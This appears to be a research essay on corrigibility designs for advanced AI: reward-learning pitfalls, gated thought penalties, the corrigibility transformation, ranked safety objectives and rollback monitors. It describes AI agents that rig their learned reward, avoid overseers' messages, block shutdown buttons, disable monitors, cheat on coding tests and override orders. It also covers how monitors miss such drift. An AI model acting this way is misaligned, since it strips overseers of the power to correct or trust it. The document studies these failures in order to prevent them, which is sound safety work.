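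*Approval directed agents* describes a subtler version, in which a person called Hugh rates the actions of an AI called Arthur. The rating can be hypothetical, meaning the one Hugh would give if he had hindsight, powerful computers, many assistants and a very long time to think. Arthur could not improve that hypothetical rating by charming the real Hugh. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, summarises the hope that such an AGI would not lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to. He warns that this sounds much simpler than it is.

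Human motivation is a partial precedent for caring about hypothetical approval. Some people care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, and Byrnes's optimist points out that this gives them no reason to brainwash the cartoon character. Someone still has to write the reward function, though. Code can detect the approval Hugh expresses, but the approval he would give after a year's thought has to be predicted, and a learned prediction can be wrong or drift.

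### Agents that steer what they learn to want

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a formal version of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, where an agent has to learn its reward function while already trying to maximise reward. A brain-like AGI's reward code is fixed, but if that code gives reward according to what the overseer says she wants, the AGI can change what earns reward by changing what she says.

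A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can shift, on average, which reward function it learns. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter.

In the experiment, a simulated robot asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money lies one square to the north and gives a banker a reward of 10. A stethoscope lies one square to the south and gives a doctor a reward of 1. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the robot asks determines its reward function, and until then it treats the two careers as equally likely.

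When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot learned to go straight for the money without asking, because half of 10, minus the 0.1 penalty for the move, is 4.9. By the parents' standard this earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the robot went to the mother first just to get the answer "banker". This earned 9.5, but a robot already committed to banking could have earned 9.9 by going directly to the money.

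A research assistant could behave the same way. If reading a message from the overseer would switch its reward from the protein puzzle to the duller task, it would have a reason to leave the message unread.

Preventing the agent from shifting the average isn't enough. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

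Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. In their example, an agent is rewarded according to what someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour, so the agent can write the letter itself. If the reward instead depends on what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the letter gains the agent nothing. In the grid, a robot that treated the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it had asked her, went directly for the stethoscope and earned the 0.9.

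Counterfactual reward reduces corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running, and corrigibility requires that people can modify it then. Suppose the overseer reads the assistant's first results, finds them alarming and tells it to stop. The counterfactual reward ignores her order because she would never have written it if the assistant had been off.

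### Penalties on the thought of overriding

A thought-based penalty could apply whenever the assistant considered an override, while a behaviour-based penalty applies only when someone detects one.

Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way, which is how he explains his refusal to destroy a planet of aliens for a bubble tea. In this thought experiment, from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the aliens live so far away that no signal from them could ever reach him, and they might have no faces and communicate by gurgling. The thought of their suffering still sets off an innate reaction in him, even though nothing about them could do so through his senses.

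He proposes roughly this mechanism:

1. The brainstem has hardwired detectors for signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or certain kinds of touch.
2. While those detectors are active, a second, learned detector finds out which patterns in the world-model go with the presence of a person.
3. When nobody is there, the learned detector's learning rate drops to zero, but it keeps running. If a thought resembles the patterns it has learned, it triggers the same social reactions that a real person would.

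The third step is update gating. Without it, every thought about an absent friend would count as a false alarm, because the hardwired detectors would detect nobody in the room. The learned detector would gradually stop responding to absent friends, and people would stop minding what happened to them. Byrnes describes a similar pattern for approval in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He says the approval reward is strongest when he and another person are paying attention to each other, and then it generalises.

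Suppose that when nobody is watching, overriding is worth 0.8 to the research assistant and deferring is worth 0.2. A learned detector for the thought "I am overriding my overseer" triggers a penalty of 1, which lowers the value of overriding to −0.2, so the assistant defers. Now suppose the detector keeps learning when nobody is there to object, and each such event reduces the penalty by 10%. After four events, the penalty is 0.66 and overriding is worth 0.14, so the assistant still defers. After five, the penalty is 0.59 and overriding is worth 0.21, so the assistant overrides. If gating stops the detector from learning during these events, the penalty stays at 1 and the assistant continues to defer.

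The designers freeze only one small evaluator, and only some of the time. The critic can keep learning throughout because the rewards it learns from already include the penalty. This is the main advantage over early stopping, which would freeze all the assistant's desires.

A leaky gate would weaken the protection but might not destroy it. Suppose each supervised event moves the penalty a tenth of the way towards 1, and each unsupervised event that gets through the gate moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. On average, the penalty settles at the fraction of these events that are supervised. It has to stay above 0.6, so there must be more than three supervised events for every two leaks.

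Finding a substitute for the face is harder. Evolution could hardwire a rough detector for people, but overriding an overseer has no characteristic look or sound. Programmers might search the network for the relevant concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes leans towards this method for human emotions, but acknowledges that it brings back the dilemma of whether to keep updating the labels as the system's concepts change. A detector that stays fixed while the world-model changes could start responding to the wrong thoughts.

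The assistant might also learn to avoid the thought "I am overriding her" if it finds that thought unpleasant. Byrnes observes that people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly based on which feels better. The assistant would likewise get relief from thinking "she can't have meant this analysis". The language models that decided a home-made blade was only a small weapon reasoned in much the same way.

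It is also unclear how long a gate can stay closed. Byrnes's pessimist argues that pride in good conduct needs occasional contact with people who might catch a lapse, since people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. The optimist says that Lee Kuan Yew held great power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need such contact, designers might find the parameter responsible and set it differently in an AGI.

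Byrnes no longer thinks that paused updates explain his kindness in the Omega case. He now says he spares the aliens because his reward function responds to the right thing, namely his belief about whether they are happy. The arithmetic above supports this view. Pausing updates would preserve a penalty on the thought of *getting caught* just as well, and that penalty would do nothing once the assistant was sure nobody would find out. Rewarding thoughts doesn't guarantee alignment either, since curiosity is also a thought-based reward and Byrnes thinks it makes misalignment worse.

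### The corrigibility transformation

A bonus for accepting correction can be too small to matter or so large that the agent seeks correction out. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) constructs a reward designed to avoid both problems. This reward favors the choices that would be best if the agent were going to refuse correction, whether or not it actually refuses.

Imagine a robot on its way to a target. On the direct route it crosses a tile where, nine times out of ten, it receives a request to shut down. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose that reaching the target directly is worth 10, and reaching it by way of the button is worth 8. Hudson's construction has four steps:

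1. With every action, let the agent also choose whether to accept or reject any correction that arrives through an approved channel. Rejecting costs nothing.
2. For each action, estimate how much reward the agent would earn under its original goal if it rejected corrections and carried on. Call this Q(action, reject).
3. Pay the agent that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, even if it has chosen to accept. Set γ to zero, so that the agent cares only about this payment.
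4. Add a bonus, δ, for accepting.

The new rewards are therefore:

R(action, reject) = Q(action, reject)

R(action, accept) = Q(action, reject) + δ

With δ at 1, the robot's options look like this:

| Choice | Worth under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button, reject shutdown | 8 | 8 |
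| Press the button, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The direct route with acceptance is now the best choice, although it was originally worth only 1 because the robot would reach the target one time in ten.

The safety proposal begins by letting the agent refuse. If the robot had no way to refuse, its best option under the original goal would be to press the button, and step 3 would reward it for doing so. When it can refuse without penalty, it gains nothing from a detour that lowers its reward. Its only incentive to resist is then in a single yes-or-no choice, and a small bonus is enough to make it accept. By contrast, the system in the shutdown example needed a reward of more than 10. Hudson's agent also gets δ for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

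Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent would choose the same actions even if it knew its goal would survive every approved correction. This holds if the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. Hudson also proves that, until the first correction request, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. This result also requires that an action's effects, apart from those on the goal itself, are the same whichever goal the agent has. Blocking requests must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it will be indifferent between blocking them and leaving them alone.

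### What happened in the gridworlds

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks with learned critics. In one gridworld, the agent had to cross two shutdown tiles and was supposed to accept shutdown from the approved one and disable the other. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an approved shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum, since requests arrived only 90% of the time. Ordinary actor-critic agents did so in 6%. Agents that had no way to refuse pressed the button that blocked the approved channel in 62.5% of runs.

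A direct bonus for accepting shutdown had little effect. Agents that received 128 for accepting, compared with 32 for reaching the goal, accepted in only 9% of runs. All the agents had begun with practice at rejecting shutdown. Those offered the bonus received it only when they accepted an actual request, so they may seldom have discovered it, whereas the transformed agents received δ every time they chose to accept.

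In the other gridworld, agents picked fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents accepted the update about 5% of the time, and transformed agents accepted it 95% to 98% of the time. A large bonus worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents with the large bonus also tended to ignore ripe fruit next to them and look for supervised fruit to collect the bonus. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

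Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by changing their instructions. On coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the share of attempts in which they disabled a monitor fell from 73% to 1%. This is weaker evidence, because the new instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually disable it. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, so accepting oversight did not make them behave well otherwise.

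### Would the transformation survive an imperfect critic?

A brain-like AGI would have to learn Q(action, reject), and some of its estimates would be wrong. These errors don't change the difference between the rewards for accepting and rejecting an approved correction, because the same estimate appears in both and cancels out. The reward for accepting is always exactly δ higher.

The choice between the direct route and the button has no such protection. If the critic underestimates the value of the direct route by more than 2, the robot will prefer to press the button. The robot's good behaviour could cause this error, because once it always accepts shutdown, it stops learning what happens when it refuses. Hudson's method keeps accepted shutdowns out of the estimate for refusing, but they could still affect that estimate in a network with shared parameters. Suppose each accepted shutdown,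 which gives no reward, also moves Q(direct, reject) a tenth of the way towards zero. After three shutdowns, the estimate has fallen from 10 to 7.29, and the robot heads for the button.

Hudson's remedy is to let some rejections of corrections take effect, so that the critic keeps learning about them. This is harmless in a gridworld, but the overseers of an AGI would have to let it ignore some real corrections.

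The proof also concerns an agent that cares only about its immediate payment, so all the foresight is in the estimate. Hudson proves that even if the agent learns a distorted version of its goal, it has no reason to tamper with that goal as long as it is indifferent to later rewards. Hudson thinks it reasonable to expect this indifference by default, unless something in training produces long-term goals. But a brain-like AGI attaches value to whatever precedes reward, so years of solved puzzles might leave it wanting solved puzzles for their own sake. Byrnes expects any effective AGI to have long-range desires of this kind. If he is right, the guarantee would not apply, although the reward would still favour accepting correction.

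### Putting deference first

The designers could also rank the system's objectives, so that no amount of task reward can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. deference, which means waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
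4. avoiding irreversible side effects
5. doing the task

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, and the gaps between the weights enforce the ranking. In a simple case where the task score also lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Waiting for approval instead of acting without it raises the agent's deference score from −1 to 1, which adds 14 to the weighted sum. The agent therefore waits, because it could gain at most 13 by not waiting (8 on truthfulness, 3 on side effects and 2 on the task).

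Nayebi proves that in a single round, any agent that maximises this sum will wait for approval, leave the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, then do the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds even if the person makes mistakes or knows less than the agent. The guarantee requires a limit on the task reward, so a curiosity drive with unlimited reward would break it. It also requires correct definitions of the five scores.

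The guarantee weakens when the agent has to learn the scores. With the weights above, the chance of a failure in one round is at most 2.33 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error). If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%. The scoring error is the largest error in any possible situation, not the average, so a learned critic that is excellent on everyday orders could still have a large scoring error because of a rare shutdown.

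Nayebi's result for repeated rounds is even more restrictive. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights in the simple case above. One of these margins can be no larger than the fourth weight, which is at most a quarter of W, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward one round away then counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. Hudson's gridworld agents used a γ of 0.95. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.05, it includes a factor of 421 after three rounds and 168,421 after five, so even tiny errors soon make it meaningless. The theorem therefore offers no assurance about a far-sighted agent, though it doesn't show that ranking would fail in one.

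A brain-like AGI would need some changes to keep deference ranked above the task. If a single critic learned to predict the weighted total of the scores, deference would be just one part of that total, and interference could change the prediction like any other. Separate predictors for each score, like Byrnes's Thought Assessors, would let the code check deference before it considered the task.

The ranking might also be hard to revise. Nayebi suggests adding a penalty to the fourth score for changing the agent's values or getting people to change them. An agent with that penalty would accept shutdown, but it would have a reason not to tell its overseers that they had ranked its objectives badly.

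### Monitors that undo changes

Designers could also let the system's values change and reverse the changes they don't want. A fixed program might compare the assistant's critic with a saved version and restore the old values if deference has weakened too much. An earlier copy of the assistant could do the same job with more judgement. *Approval directed agents* suggests a similar arrangement, in which an agent called Arthur oversees his more powerful successor.

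Such a monitor would need to measure the margin between Q(defer) and Q(override) across many kinds of conflict, including cases where the assistant believes nobody is watching. Monitoring behaviour alone wouldn't be enough, since the assistant in the worked example kept obeying while its deference declined. Counting every changed preference would produce too many alarms because of policy churn.

In the example, this margin starts at 0.4. If the monitor intervenes when the margin falls below 0.2, it first does so after the third deferral, when Q(defer) is 0.78 and Q(override) is 0.6. It restores Q(defer) to 1, and three deferrals later it has to do so again. This continues for as long as the assistant works, unless someone changes the rewards. Restoring the whole network would also erase what the assistant had learned about proteins in the meantime. Restoring only its deference would require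 knowing which parameters hold it.

The margin would still not reveal the assistant's motive. The assistant that overrode an order after reading the project log had not changed its values, so a monitor that read only its values would have found nothing wrong. The monitor would also have to test what the assistant plans to do as its beliefs change, and judge whether a new plan reflects better understanding or a weaker wish to be corrected. That would require something close to the corrigibility-meter that Byrnes says nobody has.

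An earlier copy of the assistant might make that judgement well at first, but it would lack the concepts the assistant learned later. Newer copies would understand more but might already have drifted. If each copy lets its successor be 2% less deferential than itself, only about 36% of the original deference remains after 50 successions, though no single copy allowed a large change. Comparing every successor with the original copy would prevent this, but the original would eventually understand very little about its successors.

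Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, so even a perfect measure could not settle that question permanently. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so a monitor could approve the assistant for a fixed period and then check again. However, this feasibility result assumes a complete description of the environment, which overseers could supply for a gridworld but not for a workplace.

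### How the choices compare

Some of these choices would work better together. For example, an agent that accepts correction under Hudson's scheme would also accept a rollback through an approved channel, and a monitor could alert the overseers when a standing reward had become too small. Changes in concepts remain the hardest to deal with, because nearly every choice depends on a definition of deference, correction or harm fixed in advance.

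| Choice | Reward-directed drift | Interference | Concept change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing reward for deferring | Reverses it if the reward is large and prompt enough | Repairs damage if orders are frequent | Protects only what the code recognises as deference |
| Approval as the reward | Strengthens whatever wins approval, including flattery | Repairs damage to approval-seeking, which may not be deference | The overseer can revise her judgement, but the system can influence her |
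| Counterfactual approval | Removes the gain from steering the overseer | No direct protection | Needs a lasting definition of what she would have said |
| Thought-based penalty with gating | Covers overrides that nobody detects | Protects the detector only if its parameters are separate | A fixed detector may respond to the wrong thoughts |
| Corrigibility transformation | Accepting approved corrections always pays more | Errors in the critic can make blocking the channel attractive | Accepting is a setting in the code, but other parts of corrigibility have no such setting |
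| Ranked objectives | A limited task reward cannot outweigh deference | Needs small errors in every situation | Truth and side effects need lasting definitions |
| Rollback monitor | Undoes it repeatedly until someone changes the rewards | Catches it if the monitor tests the right cases | May confuse new understanding with drift |
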